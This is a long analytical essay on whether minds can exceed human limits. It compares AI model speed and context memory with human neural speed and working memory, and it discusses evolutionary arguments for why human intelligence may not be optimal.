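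Simulating a neuron may well take far more than a thousand operations, as critics sometimes object, but most of those operations could run at the same time on different transistors. More operations would require a larger machine, but not necessarily a slower one. Only operations that must run one after another weaken the estimate.

A better objection is that the thousand steps cover how a spike carries information, but not the process that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many steps this process takes. They would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand in a row, because biology tends to do things in parallel. That is plausible but unproven. If the true number were 100,000, the machine would be only a hundred times as fast as a person.

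They present the estimate as a claim about what is physically possible with 2025 hardware. The AI systems people use now are much slower than this.

### How fast current models are

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Its 108 tasks include filing an expenses claim with evidence spread over several programs, and the typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. At 10,000 times human speed, that task would take just over half a second. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's time at about 40 minutes per task, so Astra is a little over twice as fast as a person.

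Even this comparison makes Astra look better than it is. The 40 minutes come from a simulation on the offline part of the test. Astra's score of 72.6 per cent also includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, which can hide a lot of failure. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model from Anthropic, scored 54.8 per cent on the full test with partial credit but completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks.

An earlier comparison, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), found a larger gap. On tasks that both people and AI agents completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, or were about eight and a half times as fast. Counting only completed tasks matters because an agent that gives up early would otherwise look fast.

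AI has a bigger lead in writing speed. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Astra at its highest setting takes 214 seconds to begin its answer, then writes 45 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so Astra writes about 34 words a second, while a fast typist writes about one. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

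Astra writes 34 times as fast as a typist but finishes tasks only twice as fast, partly because it writes much more than a person doing the same task would. In the 214 seconds before it answers, it has time to write nearly 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. It also has to look at the screen after each action and wait for programs to respond, though a person has to wait for the programs too.

The rest of the gap comes from how chips produce text. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* follows the delays inside an A100, an older Nvidia chip that ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model works mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers, and the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. One that makes good use of the chip takes about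 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers and needs two of these multiplications in each, one after another:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That gives 50 tokens a second, close to the actual speed of Astra and Opus 5. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times for each token. If each spike takes a thousand steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, that would be enough for 28,000 spikes in a row. A fast neuron would need nearly five minutes to fire that many times.

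Most of this delay comes from moving data. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set in training. *Cerebras*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, explains that memory speed therefore limits how fast a model writes more than calculation speed does. The chip can use the same 20 milliseconds to write tokens for many other users, so companies have had good reason to serve more people at once instead of each one faster.

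Some companies now sell speed as well. The chipmaker Cerebras puts memory and processors on the same very large piece of silicon. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced a newer machine that runs GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, at more than 4,400 tokens a second. That is about 3,300 words a second, within a factor of about three of 10,000 times a typist's speed.

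These results count against the blog post's conclusion that there is "no meaningful sense" in which current models think faster than people. That conclusion was reasonable at 50 tokens a second, which is not far above reading speed, but it isn't at 750. The post is still right that we can't infer how fast an AI thinks from a chip's clock speed. The 14-fold gain came from putting the memory in a different place, with no change in how fast transistors can switch.

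Nobody knows how much further this can go. In the discussion below the post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimates that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times as fast as a brain, but would need roughly 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. According to a reply, a single chip holding a brain's worth of these circuits would be more than a kilometre across, so the speed of light would limit it to about 300,000 clock cycles a second. The engineer would divide the work among thousands of smaller chips. Such a machine may be possible, but the engineer admits that nobody has a good reason to build it while slower machines shared by many users do more for the money.

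### Six digital advantages

Speed is only one of the brain's limits that machines might overcome. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve. Current systems have some of these advantages fully and others only partly.

| Advantage | Shown in present systems? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Yes, for text | Models can take in several books in seconds |
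| Processing speed | Partly | Astra writes far faster than people but finishes computer tasks only about twice as fast |
| Memory | Partly | Astra can work with about 1,500 pages at once but learns little that lasts |
| Moving between computers | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol runs on two very different kinds of chip |
| Exact copying | Yes | Companies run many copies of one model at the same time |
| Shared experience | In training, but hardly in use | Copies pool what they learn while the company trains them |

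In the entry for memory, the word covers several abilities. Astra is excellent at finding things in a long text. OpenAI reports that it scored 96.3 per cent on a test of picking out one of eight similar passages in texts of between half a million and a million tokens. It can also keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of space, but looking up past work does not by itself make it better at the job. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training, as a clear weakness of current models.

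This weakness also limits how well copies can share experience. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise every hour, so that each knows everything the others learned in the previous hour. Many copies of a model do something similar during training, when they work on different data and combine the results into one set of parameters. Once the model is in use, its copies don't normally learn from one another. Genewein and colleagues add that a record of someone else's actions isn't always enough to learn from. A list of a doctor's decisions, for example, may leave out the observations that made them right.

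AI models already move routinely between computers, while no person can move to a faster brain. Joyce Er of Cerebras reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) that the model loses no quality when it runs on the company's chips. Genewein and colleagues think an AI might eventually be able to move while it is running, or spread itself over several kinds of hardware.

The clearest advantages of present AI systems are that they can be copied and moved. They have these advantages because a program is a file, which has nothing to do with slow neurons or small skulls. An engineer who trains one good AI programmer can run as many copies as the available chips allow, while a school that trains a good human programmer has to start again with the next student. The case for room above human level would therefore survive even if machines never thought faster than people, but it would rest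 on the number of copies instead of speed, and adding copies has its own limits.

### Whether a faster mind is a better one

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight. It almost certainly wouldn't. A dog that thought 10,000 times as fast would have more time to plan how to catch a ball, but it still couldn't do algebra. Removing a constraint on a mind, such as its speed, therefore doesn't always make it much more able.

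Bostrom avoids this problem by distinguishing three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, as people do things that other animals can't.

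Bostrom thinks that any of his three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. This is plausible only if the minds are already good enough to try to design better ones, as human researchers are. Dogs could not do this even if there were a million of them and they thought much faster.

The reading guide argues that making a mind faster is generally worth at least as much as adding more minds. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. A single fast mind can also do the parts of a task one after another, without meetings. A group of people benefits from different backgrounds and approaches, but exact copies of one model lack that benefit unless someone deliberately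 makes them different.

Speed and numbers can both turn into quality when a mind has some chance of success and can recognise a right answer. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success. If the chance is one in a billion, 10,000 attempts have only about a one in 100,000 chance of producing one. The dog has no chance of doing algebra on any attempt, so more attempts don't help.

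Repetition helps less than the formula suggests because real attempts are not independent. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If its attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four. Sol evidently kept failing at the same tasks. Astra, a better model, solved 88.0 per cent in a single attempt, more than Sol solved in four.

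### Evidence from chess and from longer reasoning

Chess is a favourable case for speed, because the rules are simple and a program can check every move it considers. According to a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 were rated 2400 to 2500, well below Kasparov. With enough extra time but no new ideas about chess, the same programs would have been stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a supercomputer.

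But the gain is smaller than it sounds. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play has to do 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. A 10,000-fold speedup lets it look fewer than three moves further. Good programs skip lines of play that can't affect the result. In the best case, each extra move then takes about six times as much work, and the same speedup adds about five moves. For a search ten moves deep, skipping those lines can reduce the work by a factor of tens of millions, far more than the speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares estimate.

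Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. Even if search is central to intelligence, as many researchers believe, more computing power doesn't necessarily bring more intelligence. Simply giving a brute-force search more power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. The big advances have come from searching more cleverly, for instance by learning which options are worth considering.

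Language models also do better with more steps, and the hundred-step limit helps explain why. A model with 100 layers does about 200 large multiplications in a row for each token. If it has to answer a question immediately, it is limited much like a person who has one second to answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, each of which can build on the earlier ones, it can do about two million steps in a row. People do something similar when they work through long division on paper.

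Letting models reason through more steps before answering has been one of the largest improvements in recent AI. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming. Some of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which trained o1 to use the extra steps well. Without this training, a model may produce longer text but no better answers.

After the initial jump, extra time seems to improve scores less. On the index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Astra scores 55 when it spends an average of 9.4 minutes on a task, and 57 when it spends about twice as long (19.2 minutes). A 10,000-fold speedup is about 13 doublings, so it would add about 26 points at the same rate, but that rate may not hold. A better model can raise scores by more while taking less time. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly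 half the time.

The failures of earlier models on that test suggest why more time doesn't always help. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Running a model faster doesn't help if it has forgotten an instruction and doesn't check its work, because it will reach the wrong result sooner.

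As with speed, size matters less than how a brain uses it. A human brain is about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's but only a fifth as large as a sperm whale's. Larger AI models improve fairly predictably, but only if their training data grows too. Genewein and colleagues cite Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that outperformed larger models trained on too little data for their size.

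So escaping the brain's constraints makes a mind more able if it can already make progress on a problem and tell when it has done so, but not in general. Current AI meets this condition in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can confirm the result. It less clearly does so in work such as choosing a research topic, where a mistake may not show for years. The dog example is therefore a good objection to the claim that speed alone is enough, but a weak one to the claim that speed would matter for a machine already as good as a capable scientist.

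### Whether the world rewards more thinking

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even small intellectual advantages can have large practical effects and can compound quickly. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew much larger societies with the same kind of brains as the people they conquered. The example shows that modest advantages can be decisive, but not that better hardware for thinking would provide them. The Spanish advantage must have come from other sources, including steel, horses, local allies and smallpox.

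Science is a closer test, since the number of scientists has grown enormously. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of important advances and estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because lists of famous discoveries tend to include only a limited number per generation, however many people deserve a place. Still, hardly anyone would claim that a thousand times as many scientists make a thousand times as many great discoveries.

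The commenter blames organisation, saying that scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so most results go unnoticed. Another participant, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thinks the easy discoveries have run out. The first experiments on graphene were simple and earned a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable result could require stacking several perfect sheets, attaching wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath without damaging the sheets or wires.

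These explanations have different implications for AI. If the problem is that scientists can't keep up with one another's work, a million copies of an AI that read everything and share what they learn could avoid it. If the easy discoveries have run out, the copies would face the same hard problems as everyone else, and their extra thinking would achieve less and less. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and their relative importance likely differs between fields.

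The benefit of faster thinking also depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. A mind that thought 10,000 times as fast would finish in just over six months, and any further speedup would save less than half an hour.

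## Limited working memory and what a larger one would add

Thinking faster doesn't help much when a problem has too many parts to hold in mind at once. To multiply 47 by 86 in your head, you have to remember the first partial result while you work out the second, and many people forget it because they run out of working memory. This limit is another of the constraints in the first premise of the headroom argument.

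Psychologists often measure working memory by its span, the longest list a person can repeat. An examiner reads digits aloud, about one a second, the listener repeats them in order, and the lists get longer until the listener fails. In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), George Miller observed that the span is about seven items for many kinds of material.

Miller concluded that the limit on working memory applies to the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, however much information each contains. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so a memory limited to 23 bits would hold only two or three such words, but people remember about five.

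*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) defines a chunk as a group of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve chunks to someone who sees no pattern in them, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

Most people who read the 18 digits 101000100111001110 once and then look away can repeat about nine of them. Splitting the list into threes and replacing each group with a single digit, counting up from 000 = 0 and 001 = 1 to 111 = 7, gives 504716, which is easy to remember and to turn back into the original. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in such codes until he could repeat about 40 ones and zeros without a mistake.

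Cowan thinks seven is too high because people group items and silently rehearse them even without being taught a code. Experimenters can prevent this by making people repeat one word aloud during the test, or by showing them too many objects too briefly to group. People then remember three to five chunks on average, and Cowan's estimate is about four.

Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two schools. One says that the mind has about four slots, and anything that doesn't fit is lost. The other says that it can hold any number of items, but they share a limited resource, so each becomes less precise as more are added. If the second view is right, people can in some sense already hold a thousand items, but too imprecisely to use them.

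### Whether more working memory means better reasoning

People with larger working memories tend to reason better. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between the two in four groups of people, and suggested that reasoning ability was little more than working memory capacity. Later estimates vary more. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, cite average correlations of 0.48 across 86 samples and 0.72 across 14 data sets, and a reanalysis that found 0.85. The two higher figures come from statistical models that combine several tests of each ability, which reduces the influence of any one test's quirks.

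Some of the correlation may come from the tests themselves. Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic problems to measure reasoning and mental arithmetic to measure working memory, so anyone good at sums would do well on both. People who try harder will also do better on both.

If a small working memory limits reasoning, enlarging it should help. Many researchers have tried to enlarge it by training people on the n-back, a task in which a person compares each new item with the one that came, say, three items earlier. In one early study, people who trained for up to 19 days did better on reasoning tests than people who had no training. In a more carefully controlled study, people improved by 44 per cent on the n-back itself after 20 days but gained nothing on a reasoning test.

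Hagemann and colleagues also cite a review of 87 training studies. Training raised scores on the practised tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) and on other working memory tasks by about 0.3. On tests related to intelligence, such as reading comprehension and arithmetic, scores rose by less than 0.1. *Cognitive Training*, another review, found no convincing evidence that commercial brain-training games improve other abilities.

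The training results seem to count against a causal link between working memory and reasoning, but the training may have failed to enlarge working memory. Smith's drills raised his span for ones and zeros without increasing his capacity for anything else, and people who practise the n-back may be learning similar tricks. The gain of 0.3 standard deviations on other memory tasks is small, so even a strong causal link would produce only a small gain in reasoning.

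Hagemann and colleagues therefore tried the opposite, reducing the working memory available for reasoning. Sixty people solved visual puzzles while doing a second task. Puzzle scores fell when the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention. This manipulation explained 15 per cent of the variation in puzzle scores and 40 per cent of the variation in scores on working memory tests. Working memory seems to affect reasoning, but other things matter too.

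Even this result doesn't establish that more working memory would help, because reducing a capacity can impair performance even when increasing it wouldn't improve performance.

### From four items to thousands

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a machine with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that people can work out only by slow calculation. The correlations between working memory and reasoning ability in people make this idea appealing. If strong reasoners can hold just an item or two more than weak ones, a mind that held thousands might understand things that no person could.

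We can't extend the human trend to estimate how well a mind with room for 1,000 chunks would reason. Suppose that working memory capacity averages four chunks, with a standard deviation of one. Such a mind would then be 996 standard deviations above the average person. With a correlation of 0.72 between capacity and reasoning, its predicted reasoning score would be about 717 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of nearly 11,000. No test could give such a score, and we can't learn from the human data what it would mean.

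A more modest approach is to test whether capacity matters more on harder problems. Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014), in *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*, found that it did when they measured capacity with a combination of tests. That might suggest that a larger capacity would help even more on problems too hard for people. But Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) simulated three models in which capacity does limit reasoning, and the models could produce almost any pattern across easy and hard problems. We therefore can't infer from the pattern whether capacity is the cause.

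If a problem takes six facts to solve and the solver knows which six, a working memory that holds a thousand is no better than one that holds six. A larger memory helps when the solver doesn't know which facts belong together. Among 1,000 facts there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and any of them might contain the connection that matters.

Paper, the usual answer to limited working memory, can store far more than a thousand facts, but a reader still has to bring them together a few at a time. Someone who looks at four facts at once checks six pairs, so covering every pair among a thousand facts takes at least 83,250 looks, or about six weeks of full-time work at ten seconds per look. At the same pace, covering every group of three would take 13 years without a break.

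People rarely need to check everything. To find a name that appears twice in a list of 1,000, they sort the list alphabetically and look for matching neighbours rather than compare half a million pairs. Notation helps in a similar way, because a mathematician can write M for a table of a million numbers and then reason about M as one chunk.

Without a method for organising a problem, even an enormous working memory soon reaches its limit. There are about 10^23 ways to choose ten facts from 1,000, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need over eight million years to check them all. So paper and notation are good substitutes for working memory once people know how to organise a problem. A larger working memory would help most before that, when someone has to notice that two or three apparently unrelated facts fit together.

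### Ten bits a second

Limited working memory is part of a broader puzzle about how little people can think about at once. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour uses only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

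Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, before making any moves, which works out to about 12 bits a second. Other estimates range from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

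| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising ones and zeros | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the typist's rate. This ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares the eye's maximum capacity with what a person actually uses. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits a second, which is still ten million times the typist's rate.

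Slow neurons alone can't explain the gap, because the optic nerve has slow neurons too. It carries so much because a million fibres work at the same time. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and make decisions, has about a billion neurons, yet people pursue one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

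Slow neurons may still limit the speed of a single train of thought, as the hundred-step argument suggests, but they don't explain why people have only one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be much smaller if people could think a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain's design goes back to animals that had to steer a single body through the world, and so never had to follow two paths at once. A machine doesn't have that history, and companies already run many copies of one model in parallel.

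The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are what matter for working memory.

A bigger problem is that the estimate measures people's choices, not the thinking behind them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 35 legal moves produces at most 5.1 bits, or less than 0.03 bits a second. By this measure, the player thinks several hundred times more slowly than a typist copying a letter.

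The measure is just as misleading for machines. GPT-6 Astra usually writes at about 170 bits a second, 17 times the typist's rate, but its lead over people at computer tasks is far smaller.

Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power keeps doubling. Their findings make that reasoning doubtful. If a brain with billions of neurons still follows only one train of thought, more hardware isn't enough, and how its parts work together matters at least as much as their number.

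### Why the limit is so low

Energy may be one reason working memory is limited, since holding more items might keep more neurons firing. But the information itself takes very little energy. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit. At that rate, a billion bits a second would take 0.00005 watts, while the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

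Processing the information takes more energy, but perhaps still not enough to explain the four-item limit. Zheng and Meister point out that AlexNet, an early image-recognition program, needed only 650,000 artificial neurons. The brain runs on 20 watts and has about 100 billion neurons, so each neuron uses about 0.2 billionths of a watt. At that rate, a thousand AlexNets would use 0.13 watts, less than one per cent of the brain's power. This is a crude comparison, because a real neuron does more than an artificial one and recognising a picture isn't a whole thought. Still, it makes energy an unlikely reason for the limit.

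Machines also need energy, though they can use much more of it than a brain can. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This makes a long memory expensive, but a company can pay for the extra computation.

In another explanation, which Cowan describes, each item takes one cycle of a fast brain wave, at about 40 cycles a second, and the whole set repeats with each cycle of a slower wave. The set can hold four items if the slow wave repeats ten times a second, and seven if it repeats 5.7 times. Because the theory can fit either number, neither is strong evidence for it. A limit set by brain waves also wouldn't apply to a computer.

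There is better evidence for interference. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from each. They made more mistakes on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list, and hardly ever chose a word that hadn't been on it. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of which belonged where. *Neural Dynamics of Attentional Cross-Modality Control* describes a model of why this gets so hard, in which the inhibition needed to keep items from disrupting one another rises exponentially with their number.

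Interference affects language models too, but it seems to be much less restrictive. A transformer stores each token separately, then gives each one a share of its attention, and the shares add up to one. Suppose one token is relevant, N others are not, and the relevant token's score is higher than each of theirs by s. Its share is then

e^s / (e^s + N)

For the relevant token to get half the attention, its score margin s must equal the natural logarithm of N, the number of irrelevant tokens. In this simplified case, a hundredfold increase in memory, from 1,000 irrelevant tokens to 100,000, raises the required margin only from 6.9 to 11.5. Real texts are harder because many passages resemble the relevant one and so have similar scores.

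A small working memory might also help people learn. Yaakov Kareev has argued that it makes patterns easier to notice, because people can hold only a small sample in mind and small samples tend to exaggerate patterns. Suppose that tall people tend to have deeper voices, with a correlation of 0.7. In samples of four people, the most common result is a correlation of almost 1. Kareev and colleagues found that people with smaller working memories were more likely to notice moderate correlations.

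But small samples also create patterns that aren't there. If two traits are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, a sample of four examples will show a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, 30 per cent of the time. With eight examples, this happens about 5 per cent of the time. A machine that remembered every example could estimate the real correlation and decide whether it was strong enough to act on, so it wouldn't need a small sample to exaggerate it.

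Some evidence suggests that a small memory can help a machine early in its training. Cowan cites a 1993 study by Jeffrey Elman, in which a neural network learned complex sentences more easily if its memory began small and grew. Later models didn't need to start small. GPT-3 learned fluent English with a window of 2,048 tokens from the start of training, although it read far more text than any child hears.

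### What language models do with a long memory

Language models offer a direct test of what a larger memory adds. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra's holds about 1,500 pages, so in this respect a mind that can hold thousands of items already exists.

A model can accept a long text and still reason poorly about it. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this with NoLiMa, in which a model has to find a fact that shares no key words with the question. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3 per cent on short texts but only 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. Most of the other models fell to less than half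 of their short-text scores.

GPT-4o failed to connect the sentence about Yuki with the question, even though the sentence was still in its context window. Connecting one fact with one question is far easier than finding an unexpected relationship among a thousand facts. GPT-4o could hold thousands of times as many items in memory as a person, so it should have had superhuman understanding if a large memory were enough to produce it.

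Newer models are much better at finding information. Astra's near-perfect score at picking out one of eight similar passages is especially impressive, because people confuse similar items. But that test measures retrieval, not how many separate facts Astra can combine.

A context window is also a poor match for working memory. It is more like an open book whose reader can turn to any page instantly. A closer equivalent of Cowan's four chunks would be the number of separate things a model can use together in one step. This number is hard to compare with the human one because nobody knows what counts as a chunk for a model.

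The ARC-AGI-3 results are a closer test of whether notes can replace memory. Astra did far worse when it could carry forward only its notes than when it also kept its hidden reasoning. Some of the difference may come from poor note-taking, and a person might take better notes. But Astra had to decide what to write down before it knew which details would matter, and people who rely on paper have the same problem.

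## Whether evolution left room for better minds

The second premise of the headroom argument is that the brain's limits come from biology and evolutionary history, not from the nature of intelligence. This premise would be doubtful if the alternatives had already arisen during evolution and none had worked better. A small working memory might then be best for a mind, and a machine with a larger one would gain little.

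There are two reasons to think evolution stopped well short of the best possible mind. People built a civilisation soon after they became able to, and natural selection is in some ways a poor design process. Either argument could be right without the other.

### The timing argument

People are the most intelligent animals on Earth, but an animal could possibly be much more intelligent. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, repeated a claim from *Superintelligence* that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that role "because we got there first".

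The reasoning is that intelligence rose slowly among our ancestors, but civilisation developed quickly once some of them were clever enough for it, so selection had no time to make them much cleverer. Similarly, a growing child who first reaches a high shelf can usually only just reach it.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give figures for how slowly selection works. A mutation that gives its carriers 10 per cent more surviving offspring takes 92 generations, or about 2,300 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. If the advantage is only 0.1 per cent, it takes about 230,000 years. By the same calculation, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 23,000 years, more than twice the time since farming began about 10,000 years ago. Most advantages in nature are small, so people today probably have much the same brains as the first farmers.

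*How minimal is our intelligence?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that climate and diet may have decided when civilisation began. Cities need food that keeps for years, such as grain, and the climate became stable enough to rely on grain only after the last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago. Nobody built cities during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, because, according to the essay, people still depended on fish for a fatty acid that the brain needs. About 80,000 years ago they evolved the ability to make it from other foods, which allowed them to leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa.

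If this is right, we can't infer from the date of the first cities when people became clever enough to build them. That could have happened long before, and selection might have made people somewhat cleverer than the minimum by the time the climate improved. This weakens the claim that people are the stupidest species that could have built cities, but it gives us no reason to think they are the cleverest possible.

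Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Language and culture let people cooperate in enormous groups, and Miles argues that success then depended on culture instead of genes, so selection stopped favouring intelligence. On this argument, the same would happen to any other species that reached that stage, so no naturally evolved mind in the universe could be much cleverer than ours.

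Culture doesn't end selection, though. Over the past 5,000 to 10,000 years, for example, dairy farming has favoured people who can digest milk as adults, and they now make up about 35 per cent of the world's adults. Even if Miles is right about intelligence, the argument supports the second premise. It means that biological minds stop at our level because selection stops there, and that wouldn't prevent engineers from improving a machine further.

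The timing argument doesn't show how much room there is above human intelligence, because minds that have only just reached a threshold may already be close to the upper limit.

### Natural selection as a designer

The argument from poor design doesn't depend on how recently civilization began. Natural selection has no foresight, so a change that would help only after several further changes usually disappears before they occur. Engineers can start from the goal and make all the changes at once.

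*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the appendix as a possible example of a local optimum, a design that no small change can improve although a large change could. Before surgery and antibiotics, our ancestors might have been better off without an appendix, because an infected one can kill. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a large one, so selection may have kept the organ because each small step towards losing it raised the risk of infection.

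Selection also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and understanding the world is only one way to do that. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on the limits of human cognition, points out that a person living in a group can do well by being likeable and relying on other people's intelligence. Social skills may then help more than good reasoning, and the two sometimes conflict.

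### Why people aren't smarter already

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made the opposing case in 2011 when discussing drugs meant to improve memory or attention. They asked why we haven't already evolved more memory or focus if more is simply better. Scientists have improved the memory of mice through an apparently trivial change, adding extra receptors of a certain kind in a part of the brain that forms memories, but Hills and Hertwig knew of no natural population with that change. They argued that such improvements have drawbacks, which natural selection has already balanced against the benefits.

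Some of these trade-offs arise within a single task. Attention is an example, because anyone working on something has to decide when to give up and try something else. Imagine picking berries from a bush, where the first berries come quickly and the last ones slowly. After t seconds you have 1 − e^(−0.6t) of all the berries on the bush, and it takes 5 seconds to walk to the next one. Your average rate is then

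rate = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

If you leave each bush after one second, you collect 0.075 of a bush per second, because you spend most of your time walking. If you stay for ten seconds, you collect 0.067, because you waste time on bushes that are nearly bare. The best time to leave is after about 2.9 seconds, which gives 0.104. At that moment, you are picking berries exactly as fast as your overall average, so staying longer would lower the average. Staying twice or half as long lowers the rate by about 14 per cent.

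A drug that makes people persist longer should therefore help those who give up too early and harm those who already stop at about the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite some evidence of this. In one study, the stimulant modafinil improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher IQs. In a preliminary study of amphetamines, people who were poor at finding a word that links several others got better at it, while people who were good at it got worse.

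Other trade-offs arise between tasks. The female pelvis has to be narrow enough for efficient walking and wide enough for a baby's large head, and the compromise makes birth dangerous. Caffeine keeps people alert, but high doses cause anxiety and unsteady hands. People with large working memories do better on many tests, yet are less likely to notice when someone says their name in a conversation they are ignoring.

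The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria could find no distinct limit to the memory of a man named Solomon Shereshevskii, but Shereshevskii complained of being bad at remembering faces. Other people remember a few features of a face, but he noticed every change of expression, so the same face kept looking different to him. Hills and Hertwig suggest that a memory that keeps everything may make it harder to separate what matters from what doesn't. This is only one case, however, and Shereshevskii's brain may have been unusual in other ways.

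When tasks trade off against each other, getting better at one can do more harm than good. Suppose that memory and attention share 100 units of brain tissue, and that each one's score is the square root of its units. With 50 units each, they both score 7.07. Moving 20 units from attention to memory raises the memory score by 1.30 but lowers the attention score by 1.59. Once selection has reached the best split, any shift lowers the total score.

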